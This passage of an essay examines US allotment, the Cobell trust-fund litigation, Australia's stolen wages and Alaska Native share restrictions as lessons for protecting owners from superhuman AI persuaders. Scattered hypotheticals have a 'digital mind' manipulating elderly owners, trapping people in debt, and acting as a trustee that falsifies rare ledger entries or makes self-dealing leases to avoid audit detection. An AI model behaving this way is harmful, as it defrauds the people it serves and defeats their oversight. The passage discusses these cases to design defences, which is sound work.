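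The explanation fits Oklahoma's county courts much better than the federal commissions. James McLaughlin, a commissioner, judged 90% of the Creeks he visited incompetent, although Lane was pressing for patents. Another, O. M. McPherson, interviewed 500 Kiowa, got 12 applications and advised waiting nine or ten years. These men did not profit from land sales, and Lane and Sells seem to have believed that owners would do better once they had to support themselves. The economist Leonard Carlson, whom nativeland.info quotes, argues that outside economic interests shaped a policy left open-ended, and denies that allotment was a thinly veiled scheme to take land.

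The commissions faced political pressure. The chairman of the House Indian affairs committee told Wise that Congress wanted competent people declared competent whether or not they wanted it. Critics also accused the Indian Office of keeping people under guardianship to preserve its own work, and issuing patents was the easiest way to answer that charge.

After Payne replaced Lane as secretary in 1920, far more applications failed, though the Burke Act and the owners stayed the same. This is the best evidence that the decision-maker mattered, because a new secretary should have made little difference if the findings had simply measured people's abilities.

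### Who kept their property

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Native people then held 52.1 million acres, according to Wilson's *Indian Land Problems*. About two-thirds of that, 34.3 million acres, was tribal land that had never been divided into plots, and more than half of the tribal land was in Arizona.

Much of the surviving land was dry and may have survived mainly because few farmers wanted it. Common ownership could also protect very valuable property, as it did for the Osage. Guardians stole much of individual Osage people's income, but none could sell the oil field, and the tribe still had it in 1934. The same protection meant that owners could not easily borrow against trust land and depended on federal accounts for much of the income from it.

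A digital mind that wanted human property could favour whichever competency finding made the asset easier to take. It might campaign for older people's freedom to give away what they own in order to get Helen's house, or argue that people like her needed guardians in order to get a pension that she could not sign away. Both campaigns could use true stories and win over sincere officials like Lane.

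It could also copy Jefferson and sell people useful services at cost, on credit, until they owed more than they could repay. Humans could respond by holding their most important assets in common, as the Osage did, so that no single owner could lose them. This would protect the assets from a taker that could persuade only a few people at a time, but not from one that could persuade a majority to vote for a sale.

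## Money held in trust by the state: Cobell v. Salazar and Australia's stolen wages

Native Americans whose plots stayed in trust after 1934 kept their land but did not control the income from it. The United States leased out the land, collected the payments and had a duty to pass them on. Australian governments held the wages of many Aboriginal workers in a similar way. When people in either country asked how much was missing, they had to rely on records that the government had kept and often lost.

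### Accounts without reliable balances

Judge Sentelle (2001), in *Cobell v. Norton*, explains that owners of trust land needed federal approval even to lease it. Suppose a rancher wants to graze cattle on a woman's plot in Montana. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the Interior Department, approves the lease and collects the rent. The Treasury pools the money with everyone else's in one large account, and an Interior office records how much is hers in a ledger called an Individual Indian Money account. She receives a cheque, but she can't know whether the amount is right unless somebody tells her what the rancher paid.

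These accounts took in money from grazing, timber, oil, gas, minerals and rights of way on about 11 million acres. Each generation of heirs divided the plots further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012), the department counted 1.4 million separate interests in 58,000 tracts, or about 24 per tract.

By the late 1990s the government did not know how many accounts it was running. Its system listed more than 300,000, while account holders believed there were over 500,000. It had no current address for about 46,000 of them. The Treasury routinely destroyed documents after six years and seven months, including those that concerned the trust. The interior secretary, Bruce Babbitt, testified that his department could not produce an accounting for most account holders.

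Congress already knew about these problems. A House committee had criticised the department harshly in 1992, and an independent study had estimated that reconciling the accounts would cost over $200 million and be only about 85% reliable. In 1994 Congress passed a law that set out the duty to account and created a special trustee to oversee reform. But the law provided no money for the trustee's office, and he reported to the interior secretary, whose department he was overseeing. The first special trustee, Paul Homan, resigned in 1999 after Babbitt reorganised the office without consulting him.

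### Cobell's suit

In June 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, and other account holders sued the officials responsible for the accounts. They asked for an accounting, a statement of the money received, paid out and remaining. At first they asked for no money beyond their legal costs.

Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to hand over records for the trial. When it didn't, he held Babbitt, the treasury secretary Robert Rubin and an assistant interior secretary in contempt of court. At the time, the Treasury was destroying potentially relevant documents, and officials had not told the judge. In December 1999, after a six-week trial, Lamberth ruled that the government had breached its duties and owed an accurate accounting of all the money in the trust, no matter when it had been deposited. The appeals court largely upheld this in 2001. Sentelle observed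 that the little progress the government had made seemed to result more from the lawsuit than from diligence.

In September 2002 Lamberth also held Babbitt's successor, Gale Norton, and one of her assistant secretaries in contempt. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) appealed on their behalf, and the appeals court overturned the finding in 2003.

The government proposed to spend $335 million over five years on an accounting that would check small transactions by sampling. In 2003 Lamberth ordered a much fuller accounting, which had to go back to 1887 and could not use sampling for income from land. The appeals court later put the cost of his order at more than $10 billion.

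Within weeks, Congress passed a law saying that no statute or principle of common law required the department to carry out the accounting before the end of 2004, unless Congress first defined the duty more clearly. A House report warned that diverting so much money could be devastating to Indian country. When the deadline passed, Lamberth issued his order again, and the appeals court struck it down. In 2006 the court removed him from the case because his language, which included calling the department a "dinosaur", suggested bias.

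His replacement, James Robertson, decided in January 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide. He set out to calculate what the government owed without relying on a full accounting.

### Three per cent or a third

Government exhibits appeared to show that only 77% of the money the government had collected for individual owners reached their accounts. The gap was about $3 billion, which implies total receipts of roughly $13 billion. Government witnesses explained that some of the money was only passing through, such as tribal money or deposits from people bidding for leases. They conceded that they could not separate this money from the rest without tracing each transaction.

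The account holders instead compared cashed cheques and electronic payments with receipts for 1988 to 2002, and applied the resulting share to every year since 1887. By this method, $3.6 billion was unpaid. They added $43.4 billion for the interest the government had saved by holding the money instead of borrowing, for a total of $47 billion. Other versions of the claim were higher. JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009) puts it at $58 billion, and Intercontinental Cry's *Lawsuit on stolen wages* at $176 billion in 2006.

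Robertson rejected the account holders' model because it used the government's figures for money received but not for money paid out. He relied instead on the government's statistical model, chose an estimate at the cautious end of its range to allow for doubtful data, and awarded $455.6 million without interest. The award was about 3.5% of receipts, while the account holders' figure of $3.6 billion was about 28%. Most of the hundredfold difference between the award and the $47 billion claim comes from more than a century of compound interest.

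In 2009 the appeals court cancelled the award in *Cobell v. Salazar* (Sentelle, 2009). The court agreed with Robertson that it would be "nuts" to spend billions to recover millions, but held that the government still owed the best accounting it could produce with whatever Congress chose to spend. A complete accounting would have taken about 200 years. The department planned to examine about 0.3% of the 25 million transactions under $500, because it estimated that checking each one would cost more than it was worth.

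### The $3.4 billion settlement

The two sides settled in December 2009, and Congress approved the deal a year later. Hurley's *Appeals Court Upholds Historic Cobell Settlement* gives the final division as $1.5 billion in compensation and $1.9 billion to buy fractional interests in land from willing sellers. Owners had to give up land to receive any of the second sum, so it did not repay them for past losses.

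Anyone whose account had been open and in use between October 1994 and September 2009 would get $1,000 in place of an accounting. A second, overlapping group would get a base payment of $500 and a share of what remained, for claims about how the government had managed their money and land. These included claims over oil, gas, timber, grazing and water, according to Justia's *Two Shields v. United States* (2016). Robertson's award had not covered mismanagement, so the $1.5 billion settlement released the government from much more liability than the $455.6 million would have. The lawyers received $99 million and Cobell $2 million.

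Some account holders objected to the settlement. Kimberly Craven argued that it put class members in conflict with one another, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court rejects challenge to American Indian trust settlement* (2012) reports. Her worry is understandable, because people whose accounts had handled a few dollars of grazing rent and people with decades of oil royalties all received the same $1,000 for giving up their right to an accounting. The appeals court rejected her challenge and one other, and the settlement became final in November 2012.

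The Project On Government Oversight's *Crime of Century* notes that the settlement was about half what the government offered in 2007. That offer would also have ended the tribes' separate lawsuits, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Many of the account holders were old, which gave them a strong reason not to hold out for more. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. settles Indian trust account lawsuit* quotes a warning that, without a deal, many more would have died before receiving any money. Cobell died in October 2011, before the settlement became final.

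### Queensland's protectors

In 2006 Cobell spent two weeks in Australia meeting lawyers who were considering similar claims. The fullest official account of the "stolen wages" is the Australian Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Unfinished business* (2006), which relies heavily on the historian Ros Kidd's research.

Queensland's protection laws, which began in 1897, put many Aboriginal people under officials called protectors, who were often the local police. From 1904 protectors held back part of a worker's wages and banked it in the worker's name. Under official policy the money belonged to the worker, but withdrawing it required permission. Yvonne Butler told the inquiry that she had to ask at the police station. She said the officer might give her a couple of pounds if he was having a good day, but he usually told her that her account was empty.

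The committee's chapter *Trust and savings accounts* (2006) describes where some of the money went. In 1933 the state closed the individual bank accounts and pooled the savings. Each worker was left with a ledger card and did not always receive the interest. A separate fund held the wages of workers who had died or disappeared, so that their relatives could claim them. From the mid-1920s the department diverted half of that fund to its own running costs, a total of £14,986 (almost $868,000 in modern Australian money). It also spent money from the fund on a bridge and on timber for a hospital. By 1941 auditors feared that the fund would be insolvent if the relatives claimed their money.

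Officials could also steal from individual workers. One witness's father had supposedly made seven withdrawals on a single day in 1955, when people were lucky to get permission for one. In 1921 Queensland had made thumbprints and a disinterested witness compulsory for withdrawals. But according to *Previous inquiries into stolen wages and access to records* (2006), auditors in the 1940s found shopkeepers witnessing purchases in their own shops and protectors witnessing transactions they had arranged themselves. A 1923 report had found nearly half of the protectors' deductions inaccurate and recommended a right of appeal, but the department ignored the recommendation.

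Other governments ran similar systems. In New South Wales, the state held the wages of Aboriginal children whom it had sent out as apprentices, and the children had to apply for their savings when they grew up. Some then learned that their employers had never paid the money in, and the state refused to let them withdraw anything. In the Northern Territory, money left unclaimed for six years became government revenue. Many workers in Western Australia received no wages.

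### Capped offers and later settlements

Queensland made its first broad offer to these workers in 2002. *Repayment of monies by Governments* (2006) records that the state set aside $55.4 million (sums in the Australian cases are in Australian dollars) and offered $4,000 to people born before 1952 and $2,000 to those born between 1952 and 1956. An Aboriginal legal service had asked for $180 million, with $25,000 to $45,000 for each worker. The premier, Peter Beattie, acknowledged estimates that the state might owe as much as $500 million. He argued that fighting the claims could cost taxpayers $100 million in legal fees and that elderly claimants would gain from a quick payment.

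Claimants had to give up any right to sue, and the state paid for each of them to get independent legal advice first. English judges rely heavily on such advice as evidence that a gift was freely given. It did little to help these claimants, because an honest lawyer could explain the offer but could not improve it or find the missing records. One claimant said a solicitor told him, "You sign it or you get nothing", and another needed the money to bury his mother.

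The state accepted only its own written records as proof that it had controlled a person's wages, and it paid nothing to the families of workers who had already died. By October 2006 it had paid $19.1 million, about a third of the total.

New South Wales set up a more generous scheme in 2005. It accepted oral evidence and paid descendants, although Rintoul (2006) reports that it had approved only about $400,000 in claims after a year. Archivists there had just found 139 boxes of documents from a period that officials thought had left very few records.

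Larger sums came from class actions. Hans Pearson sued Queensland in 2016 over wages from 1939 to 1972, and the state settled in 2019 for $190 million, including legal costs. The New Daily's *Indigenous workers settle unpaid wages case for $190 million* (2019) reports 10,063 claimants, an average of about $18,900 each before costs, nearly five times Queensland's maximum offer in 2002. The Federal Court approved the settlement in January 2020, and by 2023 it was making orders about how to distribute the remaining money.

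Western Australia settled its stolen wages case for $165 million, according to the International Business Times' *Indigenous Workers In Northern Territory To Receive AU$202 Million*. Justinian's *How to make (more) gravy* (2025) lists the court's 2024 judgment in that case alongside those for Queensland and the Northern Territory.

The Northern Territory case, led by Minnie McDonald, covers work between 1933 and 1971, when the federal government ran the territory. The government settled for up to $202 million without admitting liability, of which $180 million was for claimants before deductions. Chief Justice Mortimer approved the settlement in April 2025 (*McDonald v Commonwealth of Australia*, 2025). *I doubt they would see much social justice in this outcome* (Brennan, 2025) reports that a judge criticised the claimants' law firm for using too many staff.

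The court had expected between 3,000 and 10,000 people to qualify, but registrations came in slowly. *Law firm administrators get more time in stolen wages class action* (Neilson, 2025) reports that the court extended the deadline to 3 October 2025, with payments due around the end of January 2026. In November 2025 the court reluctantly let Deloitte raise its charge for administering the settlement from $1.8 million to almost $3.2 million.

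### Who loses when the records are missing

When a private trustee loses its records, courts usually resolve doubts about the accounts in favour of the beneficiary. The burden of proof matters if, for example, records show that a worker earned £100 and received £30, but nothing shows what happened to the other £70. If the trustee has to prove that it paid him, it owes him the £70. But if the worker has to prove that he was not paid, he gets nothing and the trustee gains by losing receipts, because he can hardly document a payment that never took place.

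Queensland's 2002 offer put the burden of proof on the worker. In *Cobell*, Robertson began from the ordinary rule but weakened it, because he thought it unfair to apply a rule designed for a simple family trust to one that was 121 years old and had hundreds of thousands of beneficiaries. He had a point, since many people did cash their cheques, and treating every undocumented payment as unpaid would have paid some of them twice. The rule also requires a figure for the money received, and no such figure exists for many of the trust's early years.

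Even a court that resolves every doubt against the trustee can fix only a total, not each person's correct share. Consultants told Queensland in 1991 that they could not reconstruct any account holder's complete financial history. Both countries ended up paying people by broad category, so a worker whose protector had robbed him for thirty years could get the same as one who had lost very little.

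Unlike private trustees, the governments could also change the law that governed their duties. In 2003, Congress passed a law suspending the government's duties as trustee in the middle of the Cobell lawsuit. The appeals court then tied the standard of accounting to what Congress was willing to spend, so Congress could limit how much another part of the government had to explain. Congress had also passed the 1994 act on which Cobell relied, and it later approved the settlement. In the Northern Territory, the law had allowed employers to pay Aboriginal workers much less than others, and sometimes nothing, according to the Australian Government's *Settlement reached in NT historical wages class action*. Much of what workers there lost was therefore withheld lawfully at the time.

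Parks, the Nevada guardian, could also write her own accounts, but prosecutors who did not work for her eventually read them. The only outside authorities with comparable power over these governments were courts that applied the governments' own laws.

### The governments' reasons

The best argument for holding people's money was that private employers would otherwise cheat them, and some did. Queensland set up its fund for missing workers because employers were abandoning men in remote places and reporting them as dead or absconded to avoid paying them. Stations in the Northern Territory credited wages to their own shops, where prices were up to 300% higher than in town.

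Cheating by employers was a reason for the state to collect wages from them, but not to hide the ledger from workers or refuse them an appeal. Officials often failed to stop the cheating. In 1956 Queensland's protectors reported that employers were falsifying the records of workers' pocket money, and the department rejected its auditors' suggestions for tighter checks as too costly. The case for protection also weakened as workers learned to bargain. The compulsory trust account continued even after a Northern Territory official wrote in 1940 that Aboriginal people in the towns knew what their work was worth and had won higher wages, which made the account largely redundant.

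Governments also spent some of the money on services for Aboriginal communities, such as hospitals, which presumably did some good. This is a fair defence of using funds that the law had set aside for general welfare, but a poor one for taking an individual's savings or a dead man's wages. A Queensland report of 1932 found that a relief fund built from workers' contributions was replacing ordinary state spending. Aboriginal workers were therefore paying separately for services that other residents received from general taxation.

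The cost of a full accounting was a sound reason not to attempt one, because spending $10 billion to trace small payments would have helped accountants far more than landowners. But the cost was so high largely because the trustee had neglected its books for a century, so it did not justify making the beneficiaries bear the loss. It would have been fairer to estimate the shortfall by sampling and add interest, which Robertson refused to award.

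### Checking a more capable trustee

A beneficiary can check the trustee's accounts without being as clever as the trustee if someone else keeps a second set of records. If the rancher had sent the landowner a receipt whenever he paid the bureau, she could have compared it with her cheque. Queensland's workers could have used duplicate wage slips in the same way, with help from somebody who could read.

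Sampling makes this cheap even for a very large trust. If a trustee falsified 1% of its entries, a person who checked 300 random entries against outside receipts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The trustee would have to finalize its books before learning which entries would be checked. A digital mind acting as trustee might falsify only one entry in 10,000, and the same chance of finding one would then take about 30,000 checks. With so few false entries, each would have to be large to make the fraud worthwhile, so the beneficiary should also check every large transaction. AI auditors could do this for a small fraction of what the department expected to spend on human accountants, but they would need funding and instructions that the trustee did not control, which Homan never had.

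Accurate accounts would still not show whether the trustee had made good decisions. A digital mind could record every payment correctly while leasing a woman's oil land at a slightly low rent to a company that shared its goals. She could not judge the rent herself, and an expert might find it reasonable. Simple rules would help more than another review of the accounts. The trustee could be required to lease land by open auction and avoid deals with its associates, and its returns could be compared with those of a broad index fund.

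She would also need a way to leave, which could be the right to move her account to another trustee rather than withdraw everything in cash, since cash would expose her to the persuaders the trust protected her from. The new trustee would refuse responsibility for money it had not received, so the transfer would reveal any shortfall. This would fail if both trustees were copies of the same digital mind, or if the first had enough political power to suspend the right to leave, as Congress suspended the accounting.

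## Property its owner cannot give away

A restraint on alienation is a rule or term that stops an owner from selling, giving away or pledging property. It protects an owner who is talked into giving the property away, because a deed she had no power to make has no effect, however willingly she signed it. In an undue influence case, the judge has to work out how the owner came to sign, but when she had no power to transfer the property, nobody has to prove anything about the taker's methods.

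English judges once used such a restraint to protect wives from their husbands' persuasion. From the 1790s, wealthy families could put a daughter's property in trust under a clause that stopped her from selling it or pledging its income while she was married. Lawyers said this kept a husband from kissing or kicking his wife out of her property. The clause also blocked wives who had good reasons to sell. Parliament abolished the last of these clauses in 1949, after Countess Mountbatten sought a private act to free her from hers.

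### The law's dislike of restraints

Judges have long opposed restraints on ordinary ownership. If someone sells a field outright on condition that the buyer never resells it, the common law treats the condition as void. If courts enforced it, the field might never reach the person who would use it best, its owner could not borrow against it, and people long dead would control how it was used.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the modern theory in a 1972 article in the Harvard Law Review. Under their "property rule", someone who wants a house must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the owner's consent by paying a value that a court or official sets, as when a government takes land for a road. Under an inalienability rule, the owner may not sell it even to a willing buyer. All three rules can apply to the same house. The owner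 can normally sell it, the state can take it with compensation, and a sale the owner makes while drunk or incompetent does not count.

They gave several reasons for making property inalienable. A sale may harm other people, or the state may think it knows better than the owner. The owner may also want to be prevented from selling, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Allen Patawa, the Umatilla farmer who begged the interior secretary not to let him sell his land, wanted the restriction for that reason.

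Ordinary savers sometimes choose to restrict access to their own money too. In an experiment published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their money until a date or a savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28% accepted. After a year, the savings of customers who were offered the account had grown by about 80 percentage points more than those of a control group.

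It is less clear that the earlier decision should always prevail. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will grow selfish, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks, and in middle age he does ask. The older nobleman may have learned something since he signed, whereas Ulysses knew that the Sirens would distort his judgment. An owner who binds herself against a digital mind faces the same uncertainty, because it might later give her a good reason to sell.

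### Spendthrift trusts and homesteads

In a spendthrift trust, someone leaves money to a trustee, who pays the beneficiary over time. The beneficiary cannot sell or pledge future payments, and creditors cannot seize them in advance. American courts allow this restraint in trusts, though they would reject it in an outright sale. Massachusetts' highest court upheld such a trust in 1882 for Charles Adams, whose brother had left $75,000 to give him an income his creditors could not seize.

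Suppose Ruth, the 78-year-old with an online boyfriend, had inherited her savings in such a trust. Even if he persuaded her to sign over every future payment, the trustee would ignore the document. But once the trustee paid her, she could send him the money.

Most states make exceptions for some creditors, including children owed support and the government. A spendthrift clause must bind the beneficiary as well as her creditors, so she can't shield her interest from them while staying free to sell it. Traditionally, people could not protect their own property with such a trust, because they could have used it to cheat their creditors. Alaska began to allow this in 1997, and other states followed. English law does not allow a plain spendthrift clause, but it does allow a "protective trust", in which the beneficiary's right to income ends if she tries to sell it. The trustees then decide how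 to share the income among her and her family, and the buyer gets nothing he can rely on.

Homestead laws protect a home from most creditors. In Texas, the protection covers up to 10 acres in a town or 200 acres for a rural family, whatever the land is worth. The main exceptions are debts for buying or improving the home, property taxes and certain regulated loans. A lender who followed Jefferson's plan of letting people run up debts usually could not take a Texan's house.

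These laws do much less against persuasion, because the owner can still sell the house or give it away. A married Texan needs their spouse's consent to do so, which helps if the taker has persuaded only one of them. But a spouse may sign too, as the wives in *Etridge* all did, and Helen, a widow, would not have needed anyone's consent.

### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

The largest test of property that owners cannot sell began in 1971, when the United States settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) describes the system. Twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations held the land, and a thirteenth regional corporation, for people living outside Alaska, received only money. Eligible people got 100 shares in a regional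 corporation, and villagers usually got shares in a village corporation too, but nobody could sell any of these shares for 20 years.

With the ban on selling shares due to end in December 1991, a Senate committee worried that many shareholders still had too little experience of corporate business to sell without risking Native ownership of the companies. Someone who wanted a corporation's land could buy shares from one person at a time until he controlled the board, without having to persuade the shareholders to sell the land itself. Each seller would get cash and give up a tiny part of the control, but after enough sales everyone could lose the land.

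Most of the corporations wanted to keep the ban on selling shares. GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983) reports that 62 said sales should never be allowed, 42 wanted a later date, 24 wanted no change and 2 wanted an earlier date. These answers came from corporations, whose managers might lose their jobs in a takeover. A Government of Canada paper cites studies in which many Alaska Natives were prepared to sell their shares.

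Congress passed a bill that kept the ban in place indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*, the White House lawyer Patricia Mack Bryan (1988) objected to "paternalistic 'save the Natives from themselves' provisions" that Congress would not impose on other shareholders. Bryan also argued that the 1971 settlement had promised people a fair price for their shares from 1991, so the government might owe them compensation for taking their property. The House had voted for the bill by 397 to 9, and it became law in February 1988.

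U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) bars shareholders from selling or pledging their shares, or assigning them either immediately or at a future date. Creditors can't seize the shares, even in bankruptcy. Shareholders can give them to children, grandchildren, great-grandchildren, nieces and nephews who are Natives or descendants of Natives, and a court can transfer them to such people in a divorce. Shareholders can leave shares to anyone in a will, but an heir who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one can't vote them. If such a person persuaded an old man to change his will, they could therefore inherit his dividends but would have no say over the land.

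Shareholders can end the ban only with a majority of the corporation's total voting power, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep it. If holders of 60% of the votes take part, more than 83% of those votes must be in favour.

According to *Issuing New Stock* (Blair, 2016), every corporation was still privately held as of 2016, and nobody could buy or sell the shares. The new default therefore did what its supporters wanted for at least 25 years. It is harder to tell what shareholders wanted, because the high threshold would produce the same result if most of them were indifferent.

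In 1995 Representative Don Young told the House that shareholders in Cook Inlet Region, Inc., the regional corporation for south central Alaska, would like to sell their shares. Congress responded with a bill that let this one corporation buy back and cancel shares if a majority of its voting power agreed. The corporation had to offer all shareholders the same terms, and it could not buy shares held by directors, their immediate families, or any guardian, trustee or attorney acting for a shareholder. The bill therefore did not let a guardian sell a ward's shares to the corporation, nor did it let an outsider gain control.

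### What shareholders gave up

Nobody can measure exactly how much the ban costs shareholders, because shares that never trade have no market price. The corporations' profits give a rough idea of the value that shareholders cannot sell. In 2010 the 12 regional corporations with land had a combined net income of about $368 million, or $3,300 for each of their 111,232 shareholders. If buyers had paid ten times earnings, a common price for an ordinary company, the average holding would have been worth $33,000. At Arctic Slope, the richest corporation, it would have been worth nearly $150,000. Shareholders received some of the profits as dividends but could not use the rest as a deposit on a house or as security for a loan.

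If a vote to end the ban fails, the corporation can agree to buy the shares of those who voted to end it. But according to the U.S. Congress, its board may decide beforehand to value those shares as restricted stock, and the price would then reflect the ban.

The ban also removes a check on managers. Shareholders who distrust a board usually sell, and a low share price makes it easier for someone to buy the company and replace the board. Alaska Native shareholders can only vote against the board. The thirteenth corporation has been largely insolvent since 2007, and its more than 5,000 shareholders could not sell while their shares were worth something.

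### The cost of land that nobody could sell

Economists have better evidence on cost from the allotted reservations, where some plots passed into full private ownership and others, often right beside them, stayed in trust under restrictions on sale. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) compares neighbouring plots of the two kinds, so that differences in soil, climate and distance to market should mostly cancel out. It uses satellite images to measure land use up to eight decades later.

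Dippel and colleagues found that land use was 13% higher on plots with full ownership than on trust plots. This difference is relative, so if people used 20 of every 100 trust plots for a given purpose, they would use about 23 of every 100 neighbouring plots for it.

One likely cause is difficulty borrowing. A bank will not accept a plot as security if it cannot seize it, so the owner may be unable to pay for a well or a barn. Another likely cause is divided ownership. *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019) reports that the heirs to a trust plot have to agree almost unanimously before anyone can sell it or change its use. Trust plots had about 24 separate ownership interests each when the government counted them for the *Cobell* case. If a plan needed the approval of 24 owners, and each independently had a 95% chance of approving it, the plan would pass only 29%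 of the time.

Divided ownership can arise without any ban on sales. VoxEU reports that half of all Black-owned land in the rural American South is "heirs' property", which relatives own jointly because they inherited it without a clear division. Some of the cost on reservations therefore probably comes from inheritance rules and the need for federal approval, and other unsaleable property might avoid that part of the cost.

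The comparison between neighbours also has a weakness, because officials issued many of the full titles to owners they judged competent, who may have been better farmers or had better plots. The original farmer's skill should matter less after 80 years, but a barn or road from 1920 could still affect how people use the land.

More importantly, the study measures what happened to the land, not to the families who received full ownership, many of whom soon lost their land. A field that a white farmer bought cheaply in 1920 and cultivated well would count, based on the satellite images, as a success for full ownership.

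As a rough calculation, suppose a ban on sales makes land worth 13% less to a family, and that without the ban the family may be induced to sell for half the true value. The ban is then worth having if the chance of such a sale is above 26%. If the family would instead give the land to a persuader for nothing, the threshold falls to 13%. The 13% loss in value is an assumption, since a difference in land use need not equal a difference in value. But the calculation suggests that a restraint could leave today's owners worse off and still benefit people who expected to live for decades among superhuman persuaders.

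The harm also depends on the asset. A farm is less productive when its owner cannot borrow to improve it. Owners who could not sell their shares in a broad index fund would lose flexibility, but other people would still run the companies in the fund, and those companies could still borrow to invest.

### Ways around a restraint

A taker who cannot get property from its owner may turn to whoever controls it. The Alaskan ban covers only shares, so a corporation's board can still sell or lease the corporation's land. Trustees often have discretion to pay out a fund's capital for a beneficiary's health or support, and a digital mind could give them a moving and accurate account of why the beneficiary needs the money.

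Severe penalties have not always prevented this. Cherokee and Creek authorities executed leaders who sold land without permission, according to ICT. One was William McIntosh, who signed away most of the Creeks' remaining land in Georgia in 1825. The United States set his treaty aside but obtained nearly all the same land through another treaty the next year. Punishing the seller's agent did little to discourage the buyer, so a better rule cancels the transfer. Alaska Native corporations can place land in "settlement trusts", and the U.S. Code makes a prohibited transfer of that land void from the start. The Code also requires every trustee to be a natural person, which would exclude a digital mind but not stop it from advising the human trustee.

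Income is harder to protect, because an owner has to be able to spend it. If Helen's £400,000 were locked in a fund that paid her 4% a year, her assistant could still ask for each payment of £16,000. Over a long enough period, the income is worth as much as the fund. But the assistant would have to keep her attached to it the whole time, whereas if she could give away the entire fund, it would need to persuade her only once. If her attachment ended after a year, she could stop paying and would have lost only £16,000.

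She would lose this protection if she could sign away future payments, so spendthrift trusts forbid her to do so. The Alaskan law also forbids signing away dividends that a corporation has declared but not yet paid.

A long lease can have the same effect as a sale. At an interest rate of 4%, the right to use land for 10 years is worth 32% of the land's full value, rising to 62% for 25 years and 98% for 99 years. An owner who may not sell her field can still lose almost all of its value by leasing it for 99 years in return for a single small payment in advance. A restraint therefore has to limit the length of leases or require the tenant to pay a market rent every year. Loans can also get round a restraint. The lender cannot seize the property, but he can press the borrower for each income payment as it arrives, or ask her to leave him the property in her will.

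A taker can also campaign to abolish the restraint. In 2009 two former directors of Cook Inlet Region, Robert Rude and Harold Rudolph, sent shareholders four mailings asking them to sign a petition for a vote on allowing share sales. The petition needed signatures from holders of 25% of the voting power. In the mailings, Rude and Rudolph accused the board of waste and illegal conduct, and claimed that lifting the ban would have no adverse consequences.

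The corporation sued, and in *Cook Inlet Region, Inc. v. Rude et al* (2010) the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska found 32 materially false or misleading statements in the mailings. The court cancelled the signatures and ordered Rude and Rudolph to send out corrections. For three years they also had to submit any such material to the state's securities regulator before shareholders saw it. The two men had not opposed the corporation's motion, so the judge accepted its version of the facts without a trial.

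The case shows that a rule against false statements can stop a clumsy campaign. A digital mind could send each of the corporation's roughly 8,000 shareholders a different, entirely true letter without breaking such a rule. It could also try again after a defeat, since shareholders can petition for a new vote two years later, which allows about 50 votes in a century. If each vote had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. A single success might be impossible to reverse, because outsiders could own many of the shares by the time anyone regretted it.

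Congress anticipated part of this problem and lets a corporation change its articles before a ban ends. The changes can deny votes to shareholders who are not Natives or descendants of Natives, and give the corporation the first right to buy any shares offered for sale. Members could then sell their shares without handing over control of the land.

### Delays, consents and caps

A law can restrict owners in several ways short of a complete ban. Texas uses some of them for loans against the home, which it almost entirely prohibited until voters approved an amendment in 1997. The lender must wait at least 12 days after the application. The parties can sign only at the office of the lender, a lawyer or a title company, and the borrower then has three days to cancel. The total debt may not exceed 80% of the home's value. The first three rules counter the haste and unusual settings that the judges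 listed in *Odorizzi*. The 80% cap limits the damage even if the borrower is entirely convinced.

The table shows the most that Helen's assistant could get from her £400,000 under different rules if she spent one year or twenty doing whatever it asked. The table assumes that the fund earns a steady 4% and leaves out anything the assistant later earns on the money.

| Rule | Influence lasts 1 year | Influence lasts 20 years |
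|---|---|---|
| No restraint | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Two-year wait, with a right to cancel | £0 | £400,000 |
| Capital locked, income free | £16,000 | £320,000 |
| Capital locked, gifts capped at 1% of the fund a year | £4,000 | £80,000 |

A waiting period is very effective, but only against attachments that fade. Claude's effect on charity donations was no longer detectable months later, so a wait of a year or two could defeat many simple attempts at persuasion. The wait does the owner little harm unless she needs money quickly.

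A cap limits the loss however long the influence lasts, and in the last two rows Helen still has her £400,000 at the end. But a cap on gifts alone would be easy to evade, because the assistant's company could sell her worthless services at a high price. A cap on all spending would prevent this, but it would sometimes stop her from paying for an operation. She could have a separate allowance for emergencies, paid directly to a hospital or builder.

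Requiring several people to consent helps most against a mediocre persuader. If a taker has a 50% chance of convincing each of three people independently, it will convince all three about 13% of the time. At 90% each, it will succeed about 73% of the time. Family members' decisions are rarely independent, and Helen's son already likes the assistant. It would be safer to choose the people by lot on the day, as courts choose jurors, and have them decide from a written request without talking to the assistant. They would know less about Helen than her son does, but the assistant could not have spent a year winning them over.

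These designs work better together. An owner could lock up her home and enough capital for a basic income, put a two-year delay on large gifts from the rest, and otherwise spend it freely. She would have to set this up before she came under a persuader's influence, and a capable persuader would advise her against it. That is a reason to make some protection automatic, as Congress did in Alaska, with a slow procedure for opting out.

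A taker could also use these devices to obtain property. Helen's assistant might persuade her to put her house in an irrevocable trust that passes it to the company when she dies. She could not undo this when her feelings changed. Parfit's nobleman used much the same method to bind himself to give his land away. A law meant to protect owners should therefore let people bind themselves to keep property, but leave them free to cancel any promise to give it to somebody else.

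## Supported decision-making as an alternative to guardianship

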